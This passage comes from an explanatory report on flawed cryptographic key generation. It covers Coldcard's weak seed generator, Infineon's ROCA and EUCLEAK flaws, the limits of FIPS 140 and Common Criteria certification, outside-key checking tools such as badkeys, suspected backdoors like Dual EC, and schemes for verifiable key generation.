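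Owners of affected devices have to install the new firmware, generate a new seed and move their bitcoin to it. Coinkite makes an exception for people who added at least 50 private dice rolls when they created the seed. Each roll of a fair die gives log2(6), or about 2.58, bits of entropy, so 50 rolls give about 129 bits, just above the target. A strong passphrase makes theft harder, but Coinkite still recommends replacing the seed.

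### What Coldcard's reviewers checked

Coldcard's source code had been public the whole time. Reviewers had confirmed that the firmware contained the code for the hardware generator, but not that seed generation used it. Coinkite said the hardware generator did run, "but just by chance, and only for less important things". A few weeks before the thefts, Coinkite had one of the best available AI models review the code, and it found nothing serious. Coinkite assumes someone else found the flaw with AI, though it offers no direct evidence.

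The firmware's own checks did not catch the problem either. One rejected a random number if it matched the previous one. Another required at least five different byte values among the 32 bytes drawn for a seed. Yasmarang's output easily passes both. The firmware then hashed the bytes, which hid any pattern in them.

Generating many seeds on one device might have exposed the flaw. If Block's figure of 80,000 possibilities is right, a tester who restarted a Mk3 and created a seed in exactly the same way about 330 times would have roughly an even chance of getting the same seed twice. With a working generator, a repeat would be practically impossible.

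Coinkite has removed MicroPython's software generator from the firmware and added a check that stops the build unless rng_get() comes from the hardware generator's code.

### What the certificates covered

Industry rules require browser-trusted CAs to keep their private keys in an HSM with a FIPS 140 Level 3 certificate or a comparable Common Criteria certificate. eMudhra's HSM should therefore have had one, but this is unconfirmed. eMudhra's CA software also has a Common Criteria certificate, but the company traced the fault to its ceremony script. In its account of the Coldcard flaw, Coinkite mentions code reviews but no security certificate, so the case is not evidence that certification failed.

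Both cases still show a limit of certification. A certificate for an HSM's generator is evidence that the device can make good keys, but not that a particular key came from that generator. Anyone who relies on a key needs evidence of its origin, such as a record of the public key made when the HSM generated the key.

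## What certification tested and what it missed

Germany's BSI certified Infineon's faulty RSA library in 2012, 2015 and 2017, each time at the second-highest level of Common Criteria. Devices with the flaw also held FIPS 140-2 certificates. Under both schemes, laboratories examined the random number generator closely but gave much less attention to how the chip used the random bits.

### What a FIPS 140 laboratory checks

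To get a FIPS 140 certificate, a vendor gives an accredited laboratory the device, its design documents and source code, and a public policy for using the device securely. Three of the laboratory's checks concern key generation.

Like the YubiKey's self-tests, algorithm tests compare the device's output with known answers, but the tester supplies the inputs, such as a seed for the DRBG. A pass shows that the device computes the algorithm correctly, but the test doesn't cover the seeds the device uses in operation. RSA key generation has no single correct result, so the device generates some keys and the tester checks that each meets the standard's conditions, for example that both factors are prime and have the right length. Infineon's keys would pass a check like this because their factors are prime.

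The laboratory evaluates the entropy source under NIST's standard SP 800-90B. The vendor explains why the circuit is unpredictable, estimates its min-entropy, and supplies two sets of raw samples taken before conditioning. One is a run of at least a million samples. For the other, the vendor restarts the device 1,000 times and records the first 1,000 samples each time, which can expose a source that starts the same way after every power-up.

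Software then estimates the min-entropy by several methods and keeps the lowest result. The simplest method looks only at the most common value. If that value makes up a share p of L samples, the estimate is

H = −log2(p + 2.576·√(p(1 − p)/(L − 1))).

The square-root term is a safety margin for chance variation. Suppose a source returns zero 10% of the time, as AMD's Zen 5 processors did in the worst published test. With a million samples, the value in brackets is 0.1008 and the estimate is 3.3 bits per sample, however long the samples are. A source that always returns the same value gets an estimate of 0.

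The method would expose both of AMD's faults if the data contained them. But the zeros on Zen 5 appeared under heavy load, and probably at a later stage than the raw samples. A pass means NIST accepts a stated amount of entropy per sample from a source under the tested conditions.

The laboratory also checks the health tests that the device runs on its own noise. One of them, the repetition count test, fails when the same sample appears C times in a row, where

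C = 1 + ⌈−log2(α)/H⌉

and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. (The half-brackets mean rounding up.) With the figures AMD published in 2017, 8 bits of entropy per sample and a false-alarm rate of 2^−30, C is 5. A stuck noise source would trip the test almost at once. A pass means that the device can detect a badly broken noise source, but not a later fault.

### What a Common Criteria laboratory checks

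Common Criteria has no fixed list of features that every product must have. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor writes a Security Target, which sets out the product's security requirements and the scope of the evaluation. The vendor submits it with evidence that the product meets those requirements. A private laboratory checks the evidence against the Security Target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national body such as BSI oversees the work and issues the certificate.

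The vendor's choice of scope can greatly affect what an evaluation tests. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a certified network camera. Its evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. The study comes from a Masaryk University project of the same name that turns public certification documents into a searchable database.

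The evaluation levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and the vendor must supply more evidence at each level. A plus sign means the vendor added requirements from outside the level. At the upper levels, the laboratory gets the source code as well as the design documents.

Evaluators rate an attack on a smartcard by adding up points for the time, expertise, equipment, samples and inside knowledge it requires. An attack that scores 31 or more is beyond what the scheme calls "high attack potential". Infineon's chip received the strictest grade of vulnerability analysis, which a chip can get only if the laboratory finds no workable attack that scores below 31.

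Germany has separate rules for deterministic random number generators (AIS 20) and physical ones (AIS 31). Infineon's chip was in class PTG.2. For this class, the vendor supplies a mathematical model of how the noise becomes bits, and the evaluator checks it against measurements. The chip must also detect a total failure or a drop in quality while running. Under the version in force at the time, a pass meant that each output bit had more than 0.997 bits of Shannon entropy on average. A coin that lands heads 53.2% of the time would just meet that limit.

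AIS 31 requires more understanding of the circuit than statistical tests can give. But it covers the process only up to the generator's output, and the ROCA flaw arose in a later step.

### The certificates behind ROCA

BSI (2012) first certified the Infineon chip M7892 B11 with version 1.02.013 of the RSA library, which Nemec and colleagues think was probably the first version with the flaw. Infineon sponsored the EAL6+ evaluation, and the German laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik carried it out.

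In the renewal, BSI (2015) wrote that "the strength of the cryptographic algorithms was not rated" and cited a section of the German law that governs its work. A table in the same document lists the chip's cryptographic functions. For RSA, it covers encryption, decryption and signatures, with the note "only modular exponentiation part". This is the step in which a chip uses an existing key, and the table has no row for generating one.

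The table also marks RSA with keys of 1,976 to 4,096 bits as having a security level above 100 bits, meaning the best attack should take more than 2^100 steps. That is reasonable for RSA in general, but the ROCA attack on a 2048-bit key from this library takes at most about 2^64 processor cycles, based on Nemec and colleagues' estimate of 140.8 years on one 3 GHz core.

Infineon gave its own account after the flaw became public, stating that BSI had certified the key generation function as part of the library and that nobody had known of any mathematical weakness or discovered one during certification. The two accounts are compatible, because key generation was probably part of the certified product, but BSI's rules did not require anyone to rate how hard the resulting keys were to break.

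The 2017 renewal is harder to explain. The researchers had told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February, according to CRoCS. TÜV Informationstechnik finished its evaluation on 30 August, and BSI (2017) issued a new EAL6+ certificate on 5 September, six weeks before the public announcement. The certificate covered the same version of the RSA library. BSI said the renewal focused on a new library for symmetric encryption and "adjustments regarding crypto security functionality".

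Those adjustments may well have been a response to ROCA. The 2015 report lists a library manual dated June 2011, and the new report lists one dated June 2017, so Infineon revised the manual after hearing from the researchers. Infineon may have used the revision to tell card makers to avoid the fast algorithm, but the manual is confidential. BSI probably knew about the flaw by then, because certificate holders must report vulnerabilities immediately and Infineon says it developed the fix in close cooperation with the certification body. A customer who read about "adjustments" in September could hardly have guessed that the library made breakable keys.

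Later certificates still listed the old version number. BSI (2020) listed it beside version 2.07.003, and sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows a 2024 certificate that lists both versions and a third. This does not prove that BSI still approved the faulty function, because a certificate can cover a library even if the library's manual rules out part of it.

### Why the evaluators missed it

Nemec and colleagues suggest secrecy as one reason certification missed the flaw. They write that Infineon provided the library only as object files (compiled code), even for certification, citing BSI's 2015 report. But that report lists object code as the form in which Infineon delivered the library to customers. The completed checks listed by BSI include ADV_IMP.2, which requires a vendor to give the laboratory the source code of all the product's security functions. The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik,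 therefore probably had the source code.

The criticism applies better to the laboratories that later evaluated cards built on the chip. In such a composite evaluation, the laboratory relies on a summary of the chip's evaluation and checks that the card uses the chip as the chip's manuals require. It doesn't re-examine the chip's library, so makers of passports and identity cards could get their own certificates without another check of how the library generated primes.

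A more convincing explanation is that the laboratories tested the generator's output but not the keys. They were right to pass the physical generator, since ROCA does not depend on a weak one. Testing finished keys would have taken little effort. Infineon's public keys leave only two different remainders when divided by 11, while ordinary keys leave ten about equally often. The chance that 20 ordinary keys would leave only two different remainders is about one in two trillion. Twenty keys from one card would therefore have shown an evaluator that something was wrong, even if the evaluator didn't know which remainders to expect.

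Reading the source code might not have revealed the flaw. A reviewer could have counted about 309 random bits in a 1024-bit prime and thought that was enough. To see the danger, the reviewer would have needed to know Coppersmith's method and suspect that it applied. Since BSI did not rate the strength of the algorithms, the laboratory had little reason to bring in a specialist.

The FIPS 140-2 rule that p − 1 and p + 1 must each have a prime factor of at least 101 bits is a less likely cause. Nothing in Infineon's formula produces such factors. A random 1,024-bit prime almost always meets the rule anyway, since the chance that p − 1 has no prime factor that large is less than one in ten billion. For the 512-bit primes in shorter keys, the chance is a few in ten thousand, so a designer would have had some reason to care about the rule. Infineon's explanation that it wanted to save time fits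 the formula much better.

The points system may have drawn attention away from the mathematics. It is well suited to rating attacks with a laser or a probe, and it gives a secret design extra points because the attacker has to obtain confidential information. Nemec and colleagues object that this rewards secrecy. Their work supports the objection, because they recovered the formula without seeing the source or compiled code. The secrecy gave little protection and kept other experts from spotting the flaw sooner.

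Another possible factor is that vendors pay the laboratories. Janovsky and colleagues call this a conflict of interest because it encourages laboratories to pass products that should fail. There is no sign that TÜV Informationstechnik bent any rule for Infineon, and a laboratory that followed the rules could have passed the library anyway. Vendor payment may matter more for work the rules do not require. A laboratory earns nothing by spending an extra month on cryptanalysis that could upset its client, while a university group can build a reputation on it.

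### One library in many certified products

Counting the products that a flaw affects is difficult because public vulnerability records and certificate lists use different names for the same products. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software to match them. For ROCA, the software found 16 certificates directly, then 119 more that referred to one of those 16. A search for the library's version number on the official Common Criteria website found only 32.

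The 119 still need checking, because a card may use a vulnerable chip but never generate an RSA key on it, or may mention another certificate for an unrelated reason. The search can also miss products, as Estonia's identity card shows. In June 2017 EU members received an incident report from an Austrian health provider that named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues could trace those products' certificates to two Infineon chips and more than 100 related certificates. Estonia's card was not among them, because it used a different Infineon chip with the same library. The Estonian government did not realize that its cards were affected until early September.

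Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, extended the method to all 5,394 products certified by November 2023. They trained a program to distinguish references to a component from references to an earlier version of the same product. They found that a few chips supported much of the market, with the ten most widely used components affecting 23% of all valid smartcard certificates. Of 245 references the researchers checked by hand, 69% came from products that contained the whole component, so a serious flaw in the component would probably spread to those products.

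In the same study, 77 other products depend on a single certificate, more than on any other. The researchers identify it as an Infineon chip with the ROCA library. That is doubtful because another page of sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists the same certificate number with a different chip and library version 1.02.008, which is older than the version Nemec and colleagues suspect. The figure of 77 is good evidence of how many products can depend on one certificate, but weaker evidence of how far ROCA spread.

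Germany and the Netherlands try to limit this risk by requiring a new evaluation of the oldest component in a composite product every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 1% of Dutch smartcard certificates referred to a component certificate older than that, compared with 19% of French and 23% of German ones. Some apparent violations may reflect unpublished re-evaluations. Strict compliance would not have caught ROCA, because BSI's 2015 renewal was a re-evaluation, partly based on the laboratory's 2012 results, and still missed it.

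Certification can also slow down repairs, because a major change to a certified product requires another formal evaluation. The 2023 study reviewed 25 update documents for products with known vulnerabilities and found that one vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified.

### EUCLEAK

Evaluators also missed EUCLEAK, a physical leak that NinjaLab found in Infineon's elliptic-curve code in 2024. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria. This casts doubt on the explanation that evaluators missed ROCA because they concentrated on physical attacks.

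The leak comes from one step in ECDSA signing, the division by the secret one-time number k. Dividing by k modulo n means finding the inverse of k, and Infineon's code did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm. This is the same chain of divisions that finds the common factor of two RSA keys, with some extra bookkeeping. The number of steps depends on the secret. With n = 101 and k = 2, one division is enough:

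- 101 = 50 × 2 + 1

With k = 62, it takes six:

- 101 = 1 × 62 + 39
- 62 = 1 × 39 + 23
- 39 = 1 × 23 + 16
- 23 = 1 × 16 + 7
- 16 = 2 × 7 + 2
- 7 = 3 × 2 + 1

An attacker who measures the chip's emissions during this calculation can learn enough about k to work out the private key. NinjaLab studied the code on a programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, then carried out the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci. The flaw also affected newer Infineon products, including a TPM.

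Evaluators are supposed to look for this kind of leak. BSI's 2015 report says the elliptic-curve library has countermeasures against power analysis, a closely related attack that infers secrets from a chip's power use. So a narrow focus on physical attacks can't fully explain the failures.

The 80 evaluations were probably far from independent. Laboratories reuse earlier results when they evaluate a new card or a renewed chip, so a mistake in the first evaluation can carry over into the rest. Perhaps only a few people ever studied the division code closely. After NinjaLab's discovery, vendors had to have some BSI-certified products recertified with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

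### The case for certification

Common Criteria certificates do not guarantee that a product has no flaws. BSI states in its reports that it gives no warranty, that a certificate describes the product on the date of issue, and that attacks improve over time. These caveats are fair up to a point, but BSI also wrote in 2015 that penetration tests had shown the Infineon chip to be "resistant to attackers with high attack potential". A buyer would reasonably take that to cover an attacker with only the public key.

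The evaluators repeated Infineon's tests with different settings, inspected the chip's layout in the design files and on the finished silicon, and tried to break in with custom equipment. Flaws found before a product goes on sale normally stay confidential, so the public record contains mostly flaws that evaluators missed. Nobody outside the laboratories can estimate how many weak products the evaluators stopped.

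Some statistical evidence suggests that stricter evaluation helps. The 2023 study compared certified products' evaluation levels with the vulnerabilities later found in them. Products evaluated at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Severity had a slightly stronger correlation, −0.34, with the level of the vulnerability analysis requirements. The evaluation level had no clear relationship with the number of vulnerabilities.

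These results are weak evidence about chips like Infineon's, because the researchers left smartcards out of this comparison. The public vulnerability database contained only two distinct flaws for all certified smartcards, one of which was ROCA. The correlation also can't show that certification caused the improvement, since vendors who pay for a demanding evaluation may have built better products to begin with.

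STMicroelectronics, one of Infineon's competitors, announced that EUCLEAK did not affect its products with certificates covering this type of attack. Its chips find the inverse with a different algorithm that always takes the same time. Infineon's mistake was therefore avoidable, although the announcement doesn't show whether an evaluator or STMicroelectronics's own engineers were responsible for avoiding it.

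Researchers who found a timing leak called Minerva in a certified smartcard used public certification documents to trace its probable cause. The card used a certified code library with two sets of elliptic-curve functions, "secure" and "fast". According to the documents, the fast functions had no protection against power analysis, but the card's developers had apparently used them by mistake. The laboratory that evaluated the library had recorded the danger, but the card still passed its own evaluation.

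### The rules at the end of 2026

FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2, whose remaining certificates moved to NIST's historical list on 21 September 2026. US agencies should not buy products on that list for new systems. A new product with its own entropy source needs an assessment under SP 800-90B, and NIST issues separate certificates for entropy sources so that several products can use the same one. This saves work, but many products may then depend on a single assessment, just as many depended on Infineon's library.

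In 2025 NIST added the last part of the series, SP 800-90C, which sets out how to connect an entropy source to a DRBG. A design like Coldcard's, whose software generator collected no entropy after it started, would not comply.

BSI's 2024 revision of AIS 20/31 raised the minimum for class PTG.2 from 0.997 to 0.9998 bits of Shannon entropy per bit, so the coin in the earlier example could land heads no more than about 50.8% of the time. The European standards body ETSI issued guidance on quantum random number generators in September 2026. According to *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026), ETSI asks evaluators to understand the whole device instead of relying on statistical tests, and warns that AI could help attackers find patterns in the output.

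In February 2025 the EU's Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, replaced the national schemes of member states, and evaluations already in progress had another year to finish. The technical work is much the same as before, but the rules for handling flaws changed more. When someone finds a flaw, the certificate holder must analyse it, report to the certification body, and warn the holders of certificates for products that contain the component. If this duty had existed in 2017, Estonia might have heard about ROCA months earlier.

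The current checks would deal with ROCA and with a constant like the one from AMD's RDRAND as follows:

| Check | ROCA | Constant output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FIPS 140-3 algorithm tests | Miss: every prime is valid | Miss: the tester supplies the seed |
| FIPS 140-3 source code review | Catch, if the reviewer compares the code with NIST's permitted methods | Catch only if the cause is in the code |
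| SP 800-90B entropy assessment | Miss: the source is good | Catch only if the raw samples are constant |
| SP 800-90B health tests | Miss | Catch only if the noise source is stuck |
| AIS 20/31 | Miss: it stops at the generator's output | Catch, if the fault occurs during the evaluation |
| EUCC vulnerability analysis | Catch the known flaw, perhaps not a variant | Probably catch with a simple functional test |

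The source code review is less reliable than it looks. NIST's list of permitted methods for generating primes doesn't include Infineon's formula, but an earlier version of the list was already in force when products with the flaw received their FIPS 140-2 certificates. FIPS 140-3 is in one respect weaker than FIPS 140-2 at detecting constant output. The continuous test in FIPS 140-2 would have caught the constant that RDRAND returned on Ryzen 3000, in any product that applied the test to RDRAND's output. FIPS 140-3 relies on health tests of the raw noise instead.

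An evaluator today would almost certainly recognize ROCA, because the detection tool is public. But to catch the same mistake made with a number other than 65537, the evaluator would have to collect generated keys and look for patterns, as researchers at Masaryk University did.

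## Checking key generation from outside the chip

Someone who can't open a chip can still collect its public keys and look for patterns. Researchers at Masaryk University did this in 2016 and found the first signs of Infineon's flaw, a year before they published the ROCA attack. These checks are good at finding known mistakes and gross failures, but they can't prove that a key is hard to guess.

### Tracing a key to its source

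Švenda, Nemec and colleagues (2016), in *The Million-Key Question*, generated more than 60 million RSA key pairs with 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcard. They found that a public key often reveals what made it, because designers search for primes in different ways. The version of OpenSSL they tested skipped any prime p for which p − 1 is divisible by 3. Its primes therefore all left a remainder of 2 on division by 3, and the product of two such primes always leaves 1. A public key that leaves 2 cannot have come from that version. About half of ordinary RSA keys leave 2, so ten ordinary keys would all leave 1 only about once in 1,024 tries.

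The researchers combined nine bits of such evidence, including six of the key's leading bits, and sorted their 38 sources into 13 groups. From a single key, their method picked the right group 40% of the time on average. With ten keys from the same source it was right 85% of the time, and with 100 keys, 93%.

The study suggests identifying the source of an RSA key to check a remote company's claim that it generates keys in secure hardware. This would mainly catch careless companies. The study notes that people who want to hide a key's origin can generate several keys and keep one that is hard to classify, which takes at most about five tries with most libraries. A dishonest company could use the same approach to imitate a particular card. The method also depends on how RSA software chooses primes, so it doesn't work for elliptic-curve keys.

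### The Infineon anomaly

Infineon's JTOP 80K card stood out because the top four bits of its primes were always 1100, the primes' remainders on division by small numbers were unevenly distributed, and p − 1 had more small factors than usual. The ROCA formula explains the last two. For example, Infineon's primes always leave a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11. About half leave 1, which makes p − 1 divisible by 11, compared with one in ten ordinary primes.

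Švenda and colleagues listed the card's algorithm as unknown and concluded that the keys in their study generally had enough entropy to resist known factoring attacks. They had already found the pattern behind ROCA but did not yet know that it was exploitable.

Standard statistical tests detected a nearly harmless bias in the Infineon card's random number generator but missed the serious flaw in its primes. The researchers took 100 megabytes of random data from each type of card, and Infineon's failed because some 16-bit patterns appeared up to 37% less often than they should. If the remaining patterns are equally likely, this bias reduces min-entropy by only about 0.03 bits per 16 bits. The researchers then joined the card's primes together, leaving out the top two bytes and last two bits of each, and this data passed.

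A rarer fault affected all three cards of another type, Oberthur's Cosmo Dual 72K. About 0.05% of their keys contained the same prime, which was almost all zeros after its first two bits. The cause was probably a generator that sometimes returned nothing or only zeros, similar to the likely cause of the most common prime on Taiwan's cards.

Twenty keys are enough to expose Infineon's pattern, but they would have had only a 1% chance of including any of Oberthur's bad keys. To have a 95% chance of seeing the repeated prime at least twice, a tester would need about 9,500 keys. The cards in the study would take three to five hours to generate that many 512-bit keys, and more for longer keys.

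### Testing with a known key

A tester who can load a key into a device can examine its random numbers more directly. As the YubiKey case showed, anyone who learns the one-time number k behind an ECDSA signature (r, s) can compute the private key d. The same equation works in reverse, so a tester who chose d and knows the message hash h can compute k:

k = (h + dr)/s mod n.

Google researchers used this method in *DROIDCCT*. *DROIDCCT* collected 1.5 trillion samples from about 600 million Android devices over two months in 2024. The software loaded a fixed key into the phone's key store, requested signatures and recovered the k used in each one. The researchers then tested these values for randomness. One finding was that the secure part of Unisoc's phone chips produced ECDSA signatures with zeros in them, which Unisoc confirmed as a vulnerability.

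This approach exposes random numbers that the device is not designed to reveal, but it works only where the device accepts outside keys. It would not show how the device generated a permanent identity key at the factory. It would also miss a weak seed if the device passes its random bits through a good DRBG.

### Tools for known flaws

badkeys, a free tool by the security researcher Hanno Böck, checks public keys, certificates and signing requests for known weaknesses. Its blocklist covers keys that are already public or easy to enumerate. For example, a faulty change in the Debian version of OpenSSL left only 294,912 possible keys of each length, about 18 bits of entropy, according to Heninger (2017). A list can include all of them. In 2013, five years after the flaw became public, 0.34% of the SSH servers with RSA keys still had one.

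Badkeys detects other flaws with algorithms. One of them, a method Fermat described in 1643, finds RSA keys whose two primes are too close together. For example, if N = 10,403, its square root is just under 102, and 102² − N = 1, a perfect square. So N = 102² − 1² = (102 − 1)(102 + 1) = 101 × 103. The method works on a 2048-bit key if roughly the upper half of the two primes is identical.

Böck's *Fermat Attack on RSA* reports 155 such keys in internet scans and 17 more in the public logs of website certificates. Böck traced some of them to Fujifilm and Canon printers. The Fujifilm printers used a cryptographic module from Rambus. The module had apparently picked one random prime and then used the next prime after it as the second, a mistake that good random bits don't prevent. The paper's accompanying website lists a Rambus advisory for the version of the module without FIPS certification.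 Certification may well have prevented the flaw in the certified version, because the FIPS rules require the two primes to differ somewhere in their first 100 or so bits.

Google has a similar tool, Paranoid. Barbosa and Bleichenbacher (2022) say in *Announcing the Open Sourcing of Paranoid's Library* that they built it partly for "black boxes", systems whose internal workings Google doesn't know. According to SecurityWeek, Google ran it on the public certificate logs, which held more than 7 billion certificates, and found thousands with serious RSA weaknesses. Most had already expired or been revoked.

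Researchers also run the gcd method, which finds shared primes, on every key they can collect. Fried and Heninger ran it on 81 million distinct RSA keys from scans between 2010 and 2016. A match still needs interpretation because it can come from a malformed key. In January 2025, *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* found 128 login keys that shared a factor with another key, but none was a properly formed key with two large primes.

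Blocklists have gaps even for keys that anyone can download. Böck (2024), in *Certificate with compromised key*, reported that the CA DigiCert had certified a test key from OpenSSL's source code. DigiCert had about 1.5 million keys on its blocklist but had never searched OpenSSL for others to add. In autumn 2026 the badkeys project found a published test key in a list of attestation certificates for login devices. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, maintains that list so that websites can recognize approved models. Anyone with the test key could make software pose as an approved model.

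### Why badkeys missed eMudhra

badkeys could have found eMudhra's weak keys almost a year before Wayne did. In November 2025 a user named Theo Buehler proposed checking for elliptic-curve keys with very small private values. Böck (2026), in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, recalls that he already had a script that generated such keys for values up to 16. He also regularly scanned the certificates of all the major CAs. Adding the script's output to the blocklist would have exposed the key whose private value was 4.

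Böck held off because he wanted an algorithm that could cover far more values. One candidate was the "baby-step giant-step" method. If the private key d is below 100, for example, the examiner makes a table of G, 2G and so on up to 9G, then repeatedly subtracts 10G from the public key until the result is zero or in the table. If d is 47, four subtractions leave 7G. This takes about 20 steps at most instead of 100. For keys below 2^64, about 2^33 steps are enough, though the table would be very large. A related method, Pollard's kangaroo, needs much less memory, but Böck found no implementation that he could easily adapt and turned to other work.

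Böck had also overlooked elliptic-curve checks in Paranoid that he now thinks badkeys should have adopted. The missing test would have taken little work, and someone had asked for it. Even a more ambitious version would find only keys in a narrow range, so it could miss keys from a badly seeded DRBG. Those keys can lie anywhere in the permitted range, even if the DRBG had only a few thousand possible seeds.

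### Short-sleeve keys

The work that distracted Böck led to the discovery of a new class of weak keys. Keegan Ryan, a researcher he met in December 2025, suggested looking for RSA keys with too many zeros. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes keys they found in Böck's collection that had blocks of zeros at regular intervals and could be factored quickly.

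The trick is easiest to see in decimal. Take the primes 3001 and 2003, whose product is 6,011,003. Split the product into groups of three digits, 6, 011 and 003, and use them as the coefficients of a polynomial:

6x² + 11x + 3 = (3x + 1)(2x + 3).

Setting x = 1,000 in the two factors gives 3001 and 2003. Factoring a polynomial is easy even when factoring a large number is not. The method fails for ordinary primes because their groups of digits are large, so multiplying them causes carries from one group to the next. In the short-sleeve primes, most of each group is zeros, so the products fit without carrying.

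Many of the keys came from CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program. It stored large numbers in 32-bit pieces but put only 8 random bits into each piece. A 1,024-bit prime has 32 pieces, so it has at most 256 bits of entropy. That is still too many possibilities to search, as with Infineon's primes, but the structure made a search unnecessary. The program also set the prime's top bit to 1, which makes one coefficient too large for the trick. Doubling the prime solves this by moving that bit into its own piece.

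The same function produced 160-bit private keys for DSA, an older signature scheme. Each key consisted of five 32-bit pieces, so it had only about 40 bits of entropy. Trail of Bits recovered 603 RSA and 74 DSA keys from CompleteFTP. They also broke 26 RSA keys with a different pattern of zeros, some of which belonged to certificates for Yahoo and Verizon. The source of that pattern is still unknown.

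When the researchers tested a current version of CompleteFTP, it made no short-sleeve keys, because its developers had since switched to a standard library. The researchers found the fault by decompiling the program, which still contained the faulty code but no longer used it. Testing a new unit therefore provides little evidence about keys that an older version made.

### What duplicates can reveal

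For a mistake that nobody has seen before, an obvious check is to look for two chips with the same key. Suppose there are n chips and each key has b bits of entropy, with all 2^b keys equally likely. The chips form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1/2^b. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

n(n − 1)/2^(b+1).

With 100,000 chips there are about 5 billion pairs of chips. If the keys have 32 bits of entropy, there are 4.3 billion possible keys, so the expected number of matches is about 1.2. If they have 64 bits, the expected number is about 3 in 10 billion.

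The last column of the table gives the time an attacker needs to try every possible key on one processor core, assuming 100,000 tries a second, roughly the speed of fast software on a common 256-bit curve.

| Entropy | Expected pairs among 100,000 chips | Chips needed to expect one pair | Time to try every key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 76,000 | 362 | 0.7 seconds |
| 32 bits | 1.2 | 93,000 | 12 hours |
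| 40 bits | 0.005 | 1.5 million | 127 days |
| 48 bits | 0.00002 | 24 million | 89 years |
| 64 bits | 3 × 10^−10 | 6 billion | 5.8 million years |

Even at 32 bits, there is a 31% chance that no two of the 100,000 chips match. The 48-bit case is more worrying because an attacker with 10,000 cores could try every key in about three days, but an inspector would have only about a 1 in 56,000 chance of seeing a duplicate.

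The 64-bit keys are also weaker than they look if the attacker only needs to break any one of the 100,000 chips. The attacker can compare each guess with all the public keys at once, so the first match should take about 58 core-years, or about two days on 10,000 cores.

Duplicates can disappear entirely if each chip mixes its serial number into the seed, as Coldcard did. An attacker who knows the serial number still has to guess only the random bits, but would have to run a separate search for each chip, which removes the shortcut in the 64-bit example.

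An inspector with only one chip can restart it repeatedly and compare the keys it makes. The same formula applies, with keys in place of chips. At ten keys a second, the expected number of matches at 64 bits would reach one after about 19 years.

Statistical tests don't reveal a weak seed, because the output of a good deterministic random bit generator (DRBG) looks random even when its seed is weak. An inspector can detect a weak seed from the output only by knowing the exact design, suspecting a small set of seeds and trying them all.

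### Deliberate weakness

Accidental flaws tend to leave zeros, repeats or other patterns. A saboteur can avoid such patterns and choose how much entropy to leave, for example 50 or 60 bits.

The best-known suspected back door is in Dual EC, a DRBG that NIST standardized in 2006. In 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the two fixed elliptic-curve points it used could know a secret relationship between them, and could then predict the generator's future output after seeing a small amount of it. Reports in 2013, based on leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, strengthened the suspicion that the agency had planted the back door, and NIST withdrew Dual EC the next year. Testing the output could not have shown whether anyone knew the secret, because the output is the same either way. A public, reproducible procedure for choosing the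 points would have been much better evidence that nobody did.

A saboteur can also hide a weakness in the chip itself. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to weaken a random number generator modelled on Intel's by altering the electrical properties of some transistors, without adding or moving any parts. The saboteur could decide how many bits stayed unpredictable, such as 32 out of 128, and the output would still pass the generator's self-test and NIST's statistical tests. An ordinary optical inspection would not reveal the change. A Japanese team showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but the examiner has to strip down the chip, so this is practical only for a sample of chips. Becker's team did not claim to have found an altered chip on the market.

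A backdoor can also be hidden in the primes of an RSA key. Sedlacek, Klinec and colleagues (2019), in *I want to break square-free*, studied primes with a rare property. Anyone who knows an extra secret can factor a key made from such primes much faster than others can. Properly generated primes almost never have this property, so finding one that does would be strong evidence of sabotage. The researchers examined 44.7 million key pairs from 15 types of smartcard and three HSMs and found no sign of the property.

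That result is less reassuring for 2,048-bit keys, the most common size. Sedlacek and colleagues consider this back door ruled out for the 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys in their study, but not for the longer ones, because their most thorough test takes too long on primes that large. They later corrected their estimate of how rare the property is, but said their conclusions did not fundamentally change. They also had the private keys, and an inspector with only public keys would have a harder task. Comparing many keys would expose a saboteur who reused a secret, but not one who used a new secret each time. The study covers only one type of back door, and a device could make sound keys for testers and weak ones for customers.

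### Making key generation verifiable

The parties can also change how a chip makes keys, instead of examining the finished ones. The table lists several ways to do this and the earlier failures that each would probably have prevented.

| Measure | Weak random bits (Taiwan, Coldcard) | Flawed prime formula (ROCA) | Wrong key certified (eMudhra) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint randomness with proof | Yes, if the outside contribution stays secret | Yes | Yes, if the CA accepts only the proven key |
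| Secret supplied at manufacture | Yes | No | No |
| Several independent sources | Usually | No | No |
| Access to raw noise | Only if the noise source is at fault | No | No |
| Open design | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |

### Randomness from both parties

In 2002 Ari Juels and Jorge Guajardo proposed that a device and an outside party should both contribute randomness to an RSA key, and that the device should prove it used both contributions. The idea is simpler with elliptic curves:

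1. The chip picks a secret number a and sends the point A = aG.
2. The outside party replies with a random number b.
3. The chip uses d = a + b as its private key and Q = dG as its public key.
4. The outside party checks that Q = A + bG.

On the toy curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with G = (5, 1), suppose the chip picks a = 3 and sends 3G = (10, 6). The outside party replies with b = 5. The private key is then d = a + b = 8, and the public key must be 8G = (13, 7). The outside party can check this by adding 5G = (9, 16) to the point it received, without learning a or d.

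The chip must send A before it receives b. If it received b first, it could choose a to make the sum any number. Once it has sent A, it can't change a.

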